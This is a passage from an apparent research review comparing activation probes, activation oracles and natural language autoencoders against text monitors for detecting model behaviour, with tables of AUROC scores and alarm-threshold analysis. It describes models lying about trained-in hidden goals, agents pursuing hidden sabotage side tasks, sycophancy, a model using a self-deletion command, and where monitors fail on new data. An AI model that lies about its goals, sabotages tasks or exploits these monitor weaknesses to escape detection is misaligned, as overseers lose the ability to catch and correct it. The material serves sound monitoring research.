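The observer does not outperform GLM-5.3 when the text itself reveals the behaviour. On replies in which Qwen falsely claims to be human or to have run code, GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 and the observer 0.984. The observer's largest gains are on sycophancy and value leakage, where the label depends on how Qwen behaves when the prompt is different.

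Scores on the individual tests suggest that the two models in the last two rows failed for some reason other than lacking access to Qwen's internal states, although those rows are meant to show that this access explains the gain. On the lies that GLM-5.3 detected almost perfectly, Inkling-Small scored at most 0.63 and Nemotron at most 0.60. Those lies are in the transcript, so a lack of access to activations cannot explain why the two models missed them. The training or the answer format may have suited them badly. On false answers to harmful questions, where the transcript doesn't show what Qwen would otherwise have said, Inkling-Small reached 0.85 and the observer 0.81. The paper also gives Inkling-Small's average as 0.684 in the main text but at most 0.663 in the appendix.

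A better control would train Qwen on the same examples with each conversation pasted in as text, much like the single-message replays of Oldfield and colleagues. The paper includes this setup only without training. Qwen did slightly better when it read the conversation as text (0.793) than when it answered in the original conversation (0.776), so the original activations gave no benefit without training, but how much they contribute after training is unknown.

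The observer's lead over GLM-5.3 also disappears when both write out their reasoning and then state a probability. Reinforcement learning raised the observer's score in this format from 0.719 to 0.823, which only matched GLM-5.3's 0.822. The researchers suspect that a stated percentage is too coarse compared with the answer-token probabilities they used directly for their other scores.

Access to the target model seems more helpful for predicting replies the model hasn't written yet. In a multiple-choice test, the monitors received only the user's prompt and had to predict features of Qwen's reply, such as its format or the example it would name. The activation oracle was right 71 percent of the time, the observer 63 percent and GLM-5.3 48 percent. Part of the oracle's lead may come from its training, since a fifth of its training data was reply prediction and the test questions come from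 the same project. GLM-5.3 had no training on Qwen's behaviour.

### The same denial from two models

The strongest evidence that activations can add something comes from cases where the text is the same but the correct label differs. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studied statements that a model has reason to believe are false. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts. In most of these, earlier text or common knowledge contradicts the statement, so the correct label doesn't depend on which model is speaking.

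The next test used two models with different hidden goals. Both denied having a certain goal, but only one was lying. With the written reasoning removed, a text monitor that had no information about the two models' training could do no better than chance. A probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen on familiar data, it flagged 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials.

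Denamganaï's argument allows for this kind of fact, because the goal is in the weights, which the monitor doesn't have. It is also a favourable case, like the secret words in Taboo, because someone deliberately trained the goal into the model.

The gains were smaller when Hollinsworth and colleagues monitored agents for sabotage. The agents worked on ordinary computer tasks, and in some runs they also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. On SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor had 0.977. On BashArena, another set, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The text monitors saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt. The probes may have benefited from this extra text, because the activations came from a model that had read its instructions.

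A probe that only matches a text monitor can still be worth using, because it takes far less compute to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this saving as central to proposals for low-compute classifiers that detect misuse.

### Why only some studies find a gain

Karvonen and colleagues found no gain from activation tools in CHIVE, their test of causes in ordinary conversations. Differences in training may explain this result. Their tools had been trained on other tasks, and a separate language model had to interpret the output, whereas Oldfield and colleagues trained each monitor on the label it had to predict. That training raised the AUROC on hints from between 0.64 and 0.80 to at least 0.96. But the AUROC of monitors that read replays with unchanged wording rose almost as much, so most of the improvement does not depend on the original activations.

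Training may also matter because information gets lost when a tool turns activations into words. Denamganaï tested this with hints in multiple-choice questions. A linear probe on the activation could detect whether the hint had caused the answer. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a monitor that read them recovered little of this information. Replacing the descriptions with the output of the logit lens or an activation oracle didn't help much.

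Reading the whole run doesn't seem to explain why some monitors succeeded. Denamganaï's probe worked with only one activation, while the oracle in the observer experiments read every layer for up to 2,048 tokens and still scored below the text monitor on average. The oracle's training data doesn't obviously explain its lower score. When the researchers trained an oracle on the observer's data instead, the average score on transcripts from the retrained assistant fell from 0.849 to 0.817.

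Shared weights clearly help when a model has something other models lack, such as a hidden goal or a fact they can't recall. They seem to matter less for ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict its own counterfactual behaviour. Even with this training, shared weights and the full context, it predicted that behaviour no better than Llama-3.1-8B did.

The most plausible remaining explanation is that the behaviour is simple. In the hint test, the model chooses between two letters and the hint always takes nearly the same form, so a monitor can do well by measuring how strongly the model favoured its answer, which is recorded in the activations but not in the transcript. In CHIVE, both the behaviour and the proposed cause change from one conversation to the next, so there may be no single quantity for a monitor to learn. This would also explain why the same two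 models had shown an advantage for self-prediction on hints.

The pull-request test fits this explanation less well. The margin was nearly useless for Qwen3-14B in that test, but the monitor trained on the original run reached 0.94 and the best replay 0.93, so both must have used something other than the firmness of the final answer. They may have used the quality of the code, which any competent reader of the transcript can judge. None of these experiments trained a different model on the text and labels from the pull-request test, so it is unclear how much of the 0.94 depends on having the target model.

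## Why scores fall from classification to open-ended answers

Most of the high scores so far come from monitors that chose between fixed answers, and often the target model did too. Scores tend to fall when a test becomes more open-ended, but this can mean either of two changes. The target model may write a free reply instead of picking an option, or the monitor may write its own answer instead of giving a score. One can change without the other:

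| | Monitor gives a score or picks an answer | Monitor writes its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target model picks an option | A probe predicts which of four options DeepSeek-R1 will choose on MMLU: 88% correct | An NLA describes the activation just before a one-letter answer: no description mentions the hint in the prompt |
| Target model writes freely | An activation oracle picks a feature of the coming reply from a list: 71% correct | An activation oracle explains why a model is about to revise its reasoning: about 10% correct and specific |

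These results come from different models and tasks, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. Still, the oracle did fairly well on the target model's freely written replies when the oracle could pick from a list, and the NLA missed the hint even though the target model wrote only one letter. This suggests that scores fall more when the monitor has to answer freely than when the target model does.

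### When the target model writes freely

A multiple-choice answer comes down to one token, and the monitor's designer knows in advance where that token will be. Denamganaï measured how much the position matters when Qwen2.5-7B answers exam questions with a single letter. A linear probe had to detect whether a hint in the prompt had caused the answer. Denamganaï tried nine choices of activation, and these are seven of the AUROCs on MMLU questions:

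| Activation | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token of the hint | 0.61 |
| Last token of the options | 0.52 |
| Last token of the user's turn | 0.60 |
| Line break before the reply | 0.61 |
| Token before the answer letter | 0.73 |
| Answer letter | 0.59 |
| Average over the reply | 0.72 |

The 95 percent interval for the best position runs from 0.65 to 0.81, and the best of nine results is usually a little too high. But the same two choices also scored highest on another set of questions. The average over the reply probably scores well because the reply is only a short header and a letter. In a reply of several hundred words, the deciding token could be anywhere, and an average would mix its activation with hundreds of others.

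A free reply also has far more possible versions than a classification label. Suppose the model's most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step. The most likely 20-token reply then has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Even a monitor with complete information about the model could not predict the exact reply more often than that. For 100 tokens, the limit is about 0.003 percent. Many of the other versions may mean the same thing, but exact-match scoring would still count the prediction as wrong.

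A monitor can instead predict one property of the reply, such as its length. This turns the task back into classification, and the score depends heavily on the property. A monitor can easily predict that the reply to a question in French will be in French, but predicting which television show a story will mention is much harder, especially if the model might name a different one each time.

### The backtracking tests

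In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues tested an oracle on backtracking with both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. For the open-ended questions, they collected 2,000 chains of thought in which Qwen3-32B solved arithmetic problems. They had a language model mark the places where Qwen changed course, and kept those where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. The oracle received activations from a few tokens around the change, often including the word "Wait", and had to explain the change in its own words. About 10 percent of its answers were correct and specific.

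The other test had 15 questions with four options each, about the kind of change that was happening. The oracle got 66 percent right. Adjusted for chance, this is

(0.66 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.55

A blind guess at a free answer would almost never be right, so the 10 percent needs hardly any adjustment.

The drop from 0.55 to 0.10 is large, but the two scores are only roughly comparable. Giving the specific reason for a change is harder than recognising what kind of change it is, and the two tests used different samples. With 15 questions, the 95 percent interval for the 66 percent result runs from about 42 to 85 percent.

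Jakkli and colleagues also gave the questions to a language model that read only the text of the same tokens, such as ". Wait", without the activations. It got 47 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, three questions fewer than the oracle. When it had to answer in its own words, it got none of 181 cases right. A full stop and the word "Wait" contain almost no information about the reason, so the model probably chose among the options by how plausible they sounded.

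### How much the options help

Options help even a monitor that doesn't guess blindly, because they rule out most of the wrong answers. Suppose there are 100 possible reasons for a model to backtrack, all equally likely beforehand, and an activation makes the true reason 20 times as likely as each of the others. A monitor that has to name the reason will be right with probability

20 / (20 + 99) = 0.17

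If it only has to choose between the true reason and three others, the probability is

20 / (20 + 3) = 0.87

The evidence is the same in both formats. Adjusting for chance barely changes the gap (the adjusted scores are 0.16 and 0.83) because the formula subtracts only the score expected from blind guessing. It doesn't account for the 96 wrong reasons the question has already excluded. A fall like the one in the backtracking tests can therefore occur even if the oracle reads the activations equally well in both formats.

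The benefit also depends on how similar the options are. Denamganaï tested this with the line-ups of short accounts described earlier. An NLA described one activation from near the end of a conversation, without access to the line-up. A language model then read the description and picked the account that fitted it. In one version, the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations. In the other, they were copies of the true account with one or two claims changed, such as a "reality-shifting" adventure becoming a "time-traveling" one. The table gives the gain over the shuffled-evidence floor, where 100 percent is a perfect ranking.

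| Text the language model read | False accounts from other conversations | Edited copies of the true account |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 95% | 99.7% |
| NLA description, Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 12% |
| NLA description, Gemma-3-12B | 77% | 26% |
| Activation oracle's description, Gemma-3-12B | 60% | 19% |
| Logit lens, Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 2% |
| Logit lens, Gemma-3-12B | 21% | 7% |

The NLA descriptions usually identified the conversation but gave little help in telling which details were true. The transcript's near-perfect score is partly due to filtering, because the test used only edited accounts that had passed another model's comparison with the transcript. The oracle's score may understate what oracles can do, because it was given only the request "Describe this text.", which is not one of its training questions.

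The details may have been missing from the activation rather than lost in the writing. Denamganaï also trained a linear probe to predict a numerical summary of the transcript from the activation, and used its predictions to rank the accounts. The probe's gains on Qwen were 74 and 17 percent, similar to those from the NLA's descriptions. A perfect prediction of the same summary would have gained 81 percent on the edited accounts, so the summary itself was not the main obstacle.

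The hint test is better evidence that information is lost when the descriptions are written, because there the probe did find the information. Just before the answer letter, the probe's AUROC on MMLU questions was 0.87 for Gemma, even higher than for Qwen. For Qwen, it was 0.84 on questions that the model got wrong without a hint, where knowing the correct answers doesn't help. At that position, none of the 465 NLA descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Monitors that read the descriptions gained at most 8 percent. At the last token of the hint, the descriptions did reflect its content, whether or not the hint had changed the answer.

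The probe had an advantage, though, because Denamganaï trained it on labelled examples of this exact question. The NLA had no such training and no information that the question would be about the hint. The gap therefore reflects both the information lost in the writing and the benefit of the probe's training.

### One sentence instead of a score

A written answer also doesn't show how close the alternatives were. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested an activation oracle on eight models that had been given hidden goals and denied having them. They scored each denial by the probability of "No" relative to "Yes" in the oracle's answer. This score separated lies from honest denials with AUROCs between 0.80 and 1.00. But for five of the eight models, most lies scored below 0.5. The oracle's more likely answer was then the same for these lies as for honest denials, so anyone who read only that answer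 would have missed them.

Scores can fall further when there are more than two possible answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* used versions of Qwen3-8B that keep a word secret, as in the game Taboo. For a version trained to refuse all requests for the word, the oracle often wrote the wrong word but still ranked the correct one higher among its possible answers than chance would explain. Scoring only the written word ignores this ranking. Accuracy on yes/no questions likewise ignores ranking information that AUROC measures. The observer trained on Qwen3.6-27B also scored lower when it wrote out its reasoning and stated a percentage.

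### Training that rewards plausible answers

Each question in an oracle's training data has one specific answer, and training raises the probability of that answer. If the activation doesn't contain the information, the oracle can only learn how common each answer is. If the most common answer is right 30 percent of the time, an oracle that always gives it will be wrong 70 percent of the time, in the same confident tone as when it is right. Bauer and colleagues suspect that LatentQA, the set of questions about hidden system prompts, encourages such guessing. Many of its questions are about details of complicated prompts, and those details are hard to retrieve from the activations.

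Training can also teach an oracle to leave something out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* compared three kinds of oracle on models that gave hints about their secret word. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word named it 71 percent of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret word only 35 percent. A linear probe could still find the word in these last oracles' own activations, so the information was present but they didn't report it, possibly because traces of the word were present throughout their training and so never helped them choose between answers.

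An NLA's training score also does little to discourage false descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B to test how much the truth of the starting summaries matters. One started from Claude's normal summaries of text, and the other from summaries in which Claude was told to make every statement false. Another Claude model then judged whether the NLAs' claims about new text were true.

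| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before joint training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before joint training | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Joint training almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but the second NLA's claims remained almost entirely false. The first NLA's claims became less accurate as its reconstruction improved. A few true words may be enough for a good reconstruction. Even Claude's false summaries usually quoted the end of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the final token explained 67% of the variance.

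Joint training removes text that is useless for reconstruction. When the researchers ended every starting summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. But a false claim that varies with the activation can survive, because the reconstructor can learn what the claim indicates about the activation.

These NLAs were small and had little training data. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate, with about 64 percent of its claims about themes true, 28 percent of those about named people or things, and 24 percent of those about details, but it explained less of the variance (0.61). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to check claims with the reconstructor by deleting them from a description one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results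 were too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

### The relabelling argument

The earlier example of an NLA that swaps "Russian" and "Spanish" is a special case of a proof by Denamganaï that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a person can understand the descriptions. Let AV be the verbaliser, AR the reconstructor and h the activation. Let σ be a rule that replaces every possible text with a different one, without ever giving two texts the same replacement. Now change the verbaliser so that it applies σ to everything it writes, and the reconstructor so that it undoes σ before reading. The new reconstruction is

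AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

It is identical to the old one, so it gets the same score. But if σ swaps each true claim with the false claim from a rival account, a reader will choose the rival. If σ is a random rule, the reader will learn nothing from the descriptions.

The opposite holds for a monitor M that reads the text. Let J_M be its score on the line-ups. Then

J_M(σ ∘ AV) = J_{M∘σ}(AV)

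Changing how the NLA uses words has the same effect as changing how the monitor interprets them. The monitor's score therefore depends on whether it interprets words the way the NLA uses them, which the reconstruction score cannot measure.

The proof shows only what is possible, so among NLAs that people actually train, those with better reconstruction might still tend to be easier to understand. Denamganaï also had an outside language model reword the descriptions from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The median rewording moved the reconstruction by only 2 percent of the distance to the reconstruction for an unrelated activation, while shuffling the words moved it by 15 percent. This NLA therefore seems to use words mostly in their normal sense. Its descriptions still did poorly on the edited accounts, so a private code can't be the main reason.

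### Vague answers and unreliable judges

An oracle can avoid false statements by giving vague answers. When Jakkli and colleagues tested one on 77 questions about reasoning in areas such as geometry, physics and logic, Claude Opus classed 49 percent of its answers as vague or generic. An answer such as "the model is unsure about its calculation" is rarely wrong, but also rarely useful, because it fits most cases of backtracking.

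Denamganaï measures how informative an account is by how few activations it fits. If an account is true of a share μ of all activations, its information in bits is

I = −log₂ μ

The description "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, so it gives 0 bits of information. A description that fits only one activation in 1,000 gives about 10 bits. Scoring only truth favours vague descriptions, while scoring only detail favours made-up ones. Bauer and colleagues saw this trade-off when they replaced the LatentQA questions with their own. The oracle's answers became more specific, but at first it also made up more details, which they attribute to it making more claims that could be wrong.

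Researchers also have to decide whether a free answer is correct, which isn't necessary with fixed options, and they usually leave this to a language model. Denamganaï used Qwen2.5-7B to check the line-ups and found that the order of the accounts strongly affected its verdicts. When choosing between two true accounts, the model chose the same one in both orders only 28 percent of the time. Denamganaï therefore kept a false account only if the model rejected it in both orders.

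Such errors matter most when correct answers are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5 percent of bad answers, wrongly rejects 5 percent of good ones, and accepts 10 percent of all answers. The true share p of good answers then satisfies

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.10

This gives p = 0.056, so nearly half of the accepted answers are bad. Nobody has measured these error rates for the backtracking test, but its 10 percent is low enough for a fairly small error rate to change the result a lot.

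Judges can be reliable on narrow questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to decide whether an NLA description showed that the model suspected a test, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions. Judging whether an explanation of backtracking is correct, specific and useful is much less clear-cut. Bauer and colleagues tried to train oracles on a judge's ratings of such qualities, but struggled to get reliable ratings even with detailed criteria.

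### What improves written answers

Bauer and colleagues measured several changes to the training with AObench, their set of tests. The table shows how much each change on its own raised the original average of 0.244:

| Change | Gain in AObench score |
|---|---|
| Questions about the later part of a chain of thought, instead of LatentQA | 0.066 |
| Text prediction on the target model's own reasoning, instead of web text | 0.030 |
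| Five neighbouring layers, instead of one near the middle | about 0.05 |

With all of these and a stronger injection of the activations, the average rose to 0.435. The combined score for avoiding made-up or plainly wrong answers reached 85 percent, and the score for specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205. That specificity score is still low, which suggests that vagueness remains a serious problem. AObench includes both yes/no and open-ended questions, so the overall average is a poor measure of performance on open-ended answers alone.

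Giving the oracle activations from more tokens also helps. In a backtracking test on Qwen3-8B, the original oracle's explanations averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the last activation, and 2.10 when it received activations from the last 50 tokens. An ordinary copy of Qwen3-8B that read the full text did about as well as an oracle with 20 tokens and worse than one with 50. These results suggest that the oracle has scored poorly partly because tests gave it too few activations. Bauer and colleagues also found that made-up details became less common roughly in proportion to the number of activations.

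Another remedy needs no training. The researchers asked an oracle for the secret word in Taboo ten times and accepted its answer only if at least eight of the ten samples agreed. Without this rule, 46.6 percent of its answers were right. The rule kept 19.4 percent of the cases, and 94.3 percent of the answers in those were right. For 1,000 cases, this works out as follows:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
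| All answers | 466 | 534 |
| Answers kept | 183 | 11 |
| Answers discarded | 283 | 523 |

The rule removes nearly all the wrong answers but also about 60 percent of the right ones. It works well for someone who wants a few reliable leads but poorly for a monitor that has to check every conversation. It also can't remove an error that the oracle makes consistently, such as answering "12" to every arithmetic problem. For longer answers, the rule again requires a judge to decide whether two differently worded explanations agree.

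Investigators who already have a suspicion can avoid free-text answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* could limit its oracle to "evaluation" or "deployment" because the researchers knew what they were looking for. Free text is more useful before investigators have a suspicion, provided that someone then tests what it suggests. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, the correct result of a calculation was 491, but they had rigged a tool to return 492. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on that answer. The researchers then traced which internal features had influenced the reply and found that Claude's earlier result had more influence than the tool's output.

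## Whether scores hold on new data and at a fixed alarm threshold

Developers usually test a monitor on data collected in much the same way as its training data. In use, the monitor reads unlabelled conversations, and its operator has to decide in advance which scores will set off an alarm. A realistic test therefore uses a new kind of data and keeps the threshold that the researchers chose on the old kind. If the behaviour is rare, most alarms can be false even when the monitor is seldom wrong.

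### Nine tests on chains of thought

Ivanova and colleagues tested monitors on nine tasks, including the ones about when reasoning will end and whether a user's opinion swayed the answer. They trained linear probes, attention probes and probes on sparse autoencoder features. For comparison, they trained a classifier on word frequencies in the chain of thought and had GPT-5.2 read the chain of thought and give a verdict or a score from 0 to 100.

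Seven of the tasks are yes/no questions. Each number in the table is the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate, and guessing scores 0.25.

| Yes/no task | Result |
|---|---|
| Will Qwen3-32B stop reasoning soon? | Probes did well, and GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing on new data |
| Will Gemma-3-27B delete itself? | Linear and sparse-autoencoder probes did best |
| Will Qwen report more confidence than usual? | At most 0.48 on familiar data, near or below chance on new data |
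| Did the user's opinion sway the answer? | Linear probe 0.81 and GPT-5.2 0.825 on familiar data, both about chance on new data |
| Did a professor's opinion sway the answer? | GPT-5.2 without examples fell from 0.77 to 0.46 on new data; the attention probe went from 0.60 to 0.67 |
| Is this answer unusual for Qwen? | Most methods barely above chance on new data |
| Is this chain of thought unusually long? | GPT-5.2 and the attention probe did best |

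For the first two tasks, the test cases stay the same and the training data is new. The researchers trained the probes on material such as ethical dilemmas and reading comprehension, then tested them on mathematical puzzles. Every kind of probe still had an AUROC above 0.90 at predicting when reasoning would end. At its threshold, GPT-5.2's scores predicted an end in 93 percent of cases, although the true share was half. A monitor with that bias could score at most 0.14, even if all its "no" answers were right.

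The text is misleading in this task because every test case stops just before Qwen states an answer, and Qwen often states its answer and then carries on. On one question about ice cream flavours, it checked itself 13 times without changing the answer. A better prompt or a trained text monitor might do better than GPT-5.2, which had only the task description and at most a few examples, while the probes had tens of thousands of labelled cases.

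In the self-deletion task, the user keeps telling Gemma that its answer is wrong, and Gemma can use a command to "safely delete itself" if it gets frustrated. In one conversation about the holes in a sliced bagel, it used the command in its sixteenth response. The probes and the GPT-5.2 monitors that gave scores had similar AUROCs, so the probes' lead in the table's measure came from better thresholds.

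Thresholds also explain much of the sharp drop in scores on sycophancy. Ivanova and colleagues trained the monitors on the moral stories from Scruples, then tested them on questions about whether online comments were sarcastic, again with a user suggesting an answer. The AUROCs fell less than the scores at the old thresholds. The word-frequency classifier's score fell the least on this task, but it fell from 0.65 to 0.40 on the professor's hints, so word frequencies are not a reliable alternative.

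No method worked on new data when the task was to predict Qwen's confidence. Qwen reasoned about a dilemma, answered, and then rated its confidence from 1 to 10. It could no longer see its reasoning when it gave the rating, so a monitor that read only the reasoning had to predict both the visible answer and how that answer would affect the rating. For unusual answers, the problem may be that a single run contains no information about how often the model gives other answers.

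The two remaining tasks were not yes/no questions. In one, monitors estimated how undecided Qwen was partway through its reasoning, measured by the entropy of its forced answers. An attention probe explained 42 percent of the variance on familiar questions, but its median R² on new datasets was −0.88, which is worse than always predicting the average. Average entropy ranged from 0.03 on one new dataset to 0.45 on another, so the probe may have ranked cases sensibly but predicted values on the wrong scale. In the other task, methods chose which sentences to keep when shortening a chain of thought, and none did particularly well.

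*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* later tested human reviewers and GPT-style monitors with optimised prompts on the same set of tasks. Both often did no better than chance. The best method varied by task, and a combination of methods chosen on familiar data beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks.

### Learning the situation instead of the action

A probe that predicts harmful actions may only be detecting the kind of conversation in which they tend to occur. Suppose a model continues a harmful reply in 80 percent of medical conversations and 20 percent of financial ones, and the test set has equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.80, with ties counted as half, but 0.50 within either topic. It would also be useless on a third topic unless that topic resembled one of the first two in a relevant way.

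*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin, David and LeVi started a harmful reply for the model and trained probes on the activations at its last token to predict whether the model would continue it. Probes could identify the prompt's topic from the activations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When they trained on one topic and tested on another, the probe gave no benefit in five of six combinations.

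They also found a direction that separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. It distinguished the two models but did not predict what either would do, including the behaviour that the fine-tuning had introduced. The score never crossed its threshold in 342 cases where Qwen continued a harmful reply, or in 143 other contexts just before the assistant's turn.

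Smaller changes in the data can also lower scores. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) trained probes to detect mistakes in how models call software tools. The probes' AUROC was 0.92 to 0.98 within one dataset, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 at the best layers when detecting incorrect values in a different dataset. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), shortening the prompt lowered the AUROC of standard probes by an average of 0.11 on six sets of trivia questions.

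Other probes have done well on new data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect interactions that could lead to significant harm. They report an average AUROC above 0.91 on real conversations. These probes are meant to detect the situation, so it is not a flaw if that is what they learn. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* describes linear probes for 18 signs of misaligned thinking, such as those that accompany deception. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.935 on new tests of five kinds of misbehaviour and matched a strong language model that judged the text. The training conversations covered many kinds of misbehaviour, which may have made it harder for the probes to rely on one topic.

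Applying a probe at more points may help predict actions. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* applied a probe at every token of the reasoning and found that the way its scores changed over time distinguished future behaviour better than any single prediction. Monitoring throughout the reasoning can pick up decisions the model makes along the way, but it leaves less time to intervene.

### When the behaviour is rare

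Suppose 1 percent of conversations contain the behaviour, and a monitor catches 90 percent of them while raising false alarms on 5 percent of the others. For 10,000 conversations, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Behaviour absent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15 percent. In general, if π is the share of positive cases, T the true-positive rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

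πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent would raise the share of correct alarms to 48 percent. If the behaviour occurred in only 0.1 percent of conversations, less than 2 percent of the original monitor's alarms would be correct. On a balanced test set, 95 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct, so testing on one hides this problem.

Probabilities need a similar correction. If a probe is well calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, a probability of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1. When only 1 percent of cases are positive, the odds become 9 × (0.01/0.99), or about 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8 percent. This correction assumes that positive and negative cases each keep the same distribution of scores, which often isn't true on new data.

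Whether 15 percent is acceptable depends on what the operator does after an alarm. Sending 585 conversations to a slower, more accurate monitor might be easy, but blocking 495 harmless users could make the system unusable.

### A threshold that moves

To limit false alarms to 5 percent, an operator can collect harmless conversations, score them and set the threshold at the value that only 5 percent exceed. The limit holds only if new harmless conversations get similar scores.

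In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this on jailbreak monitors. They set a linear probe's threshold to give 5 percent false alarms on 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, the false-alarm rate was between 12 and 20 percent across the four target models. At 20 percent, only 4 percent of alarms from the monitor in the example above would be correct. The probe's training had also used prompts from the curated collection as harmless examples, which may have given prompts from that collection unusually low scores.

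Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead lowered the false-alarm rate to between 3 and 5 percent. But the probe's detection rate, averaged over twelve kinds of jailbreak, also fell, from 95 to 71 percent on Llama-2 and from 77 to 40 percent on Vicuna.

Robot control has the same problem. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports that one standard way of setting thresholds met its false-alarm target in 57 to 71 percent of runs on familiar tasks and at most 21 percent on new ones. The paper's proposed method sets no threshold when the data don't support one, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target.

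The target model can also change while the probe stays the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and scored the same probes again after common updates to the models. Fine-tuning reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 43 to 54 percent of cases, while storing the weights with less precision did so in only 1 to 3 percent.

A small drop in AUROC could accompany a larger drop in detection. For Duan's probe for high-stakes requests, the median drop in AUROC across all model updates was 0.014, but the median drop in the share of positive cases caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate was almost 12 percentage points. The damage was usually repairable. In a targeted test, realigning the new activations with the old ones, which needs no labels, fixed all 111 cases that needed repair. Fine-tuning seems to move the information to a different direction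 without erasing it, so an operator who checks the probe after each update can often keep using it.

### From probe scores to alarms

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined both the AUROC of four kinds of monitor and the alarms they would raise at thresholds fixed before the test. The first detects high-stakes requests, using the data from McKenzie and colleagues. The second predicts whether a model will refuse a request, the third whether an agent will carry out an instruction planted in data it retrieves, and the fourth whether a browser agent will fail at its task.

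For each, the table compares a monitor that uses only the visible text with one that also uses activations. The last two columns show the share of positive cases caught at thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5 and 10 percent.

| Test | Monitor | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Text | 0.940 | 38% | 67% |
| High-stakes requests | Text and activations | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
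| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61% | 74% |
| Refusals | Text and activations | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Planted instructions | Text | 0.786 | 5% | 58% |
| Planted instructions | Text and activations | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |
| Browser tasks | Text | 0.850 | No threshold | No threshold |
| Browser tasks | Text and activations | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Activations helped most with high-stakes requests at the stricter limit, raising the detection rate by 26 percentage points (95 percent interval, 15 to 43). But the text monitor in that test was a simple classifier based on words, so a language model reading the same request might have eliminated that gain. For refusals, the text monitor also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and activations still added 11 percentage points at the stricter limit. Activations gave no clear improvement in either test with agents.

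Cautious thresholds caused some of the missed detections. Gao wanted to be 95 percent sure that the true false-alarm rate was within the limit, so the thresholds are higher than a simple percentile would be. On high-stakes requests, the activation monitor's actual false-alarm rate was only 0.7 percent at the 5 percent limit. More harmless examples would allow a lower threshold. For refusals, however, a simple percentile would have raised the activation monitor's detection rate only from 72 to 75 percent, so the main problem there is that the scores of harmless and positive cases overlap.

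The browser monitor had no threshold because its test had only 23 harmless cases, too few to set one. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 5 percent only if none of the m cases is in the top 5 percent of harmless scores, which has a probability of 0.95^m. This probability is at most 5 percent when m is at least 59. For the same probability, a false-alarm limit of 10 percent requires 29 cases, and a limit of 1 percent requires 299.

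These have to be separate tasks, because repeated attempts at one task are likely to have similar scores. Repetition also creates more chances for a false alarm. If each of n harmless attempts has an independent 5 percent chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm on each attempt, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts is about 40 percent. If the attempts always set off alarms together, the chance stays at 5 percent. The false-alarm rate for single attempts therefore doesn't determine how often a user will be interrupted.

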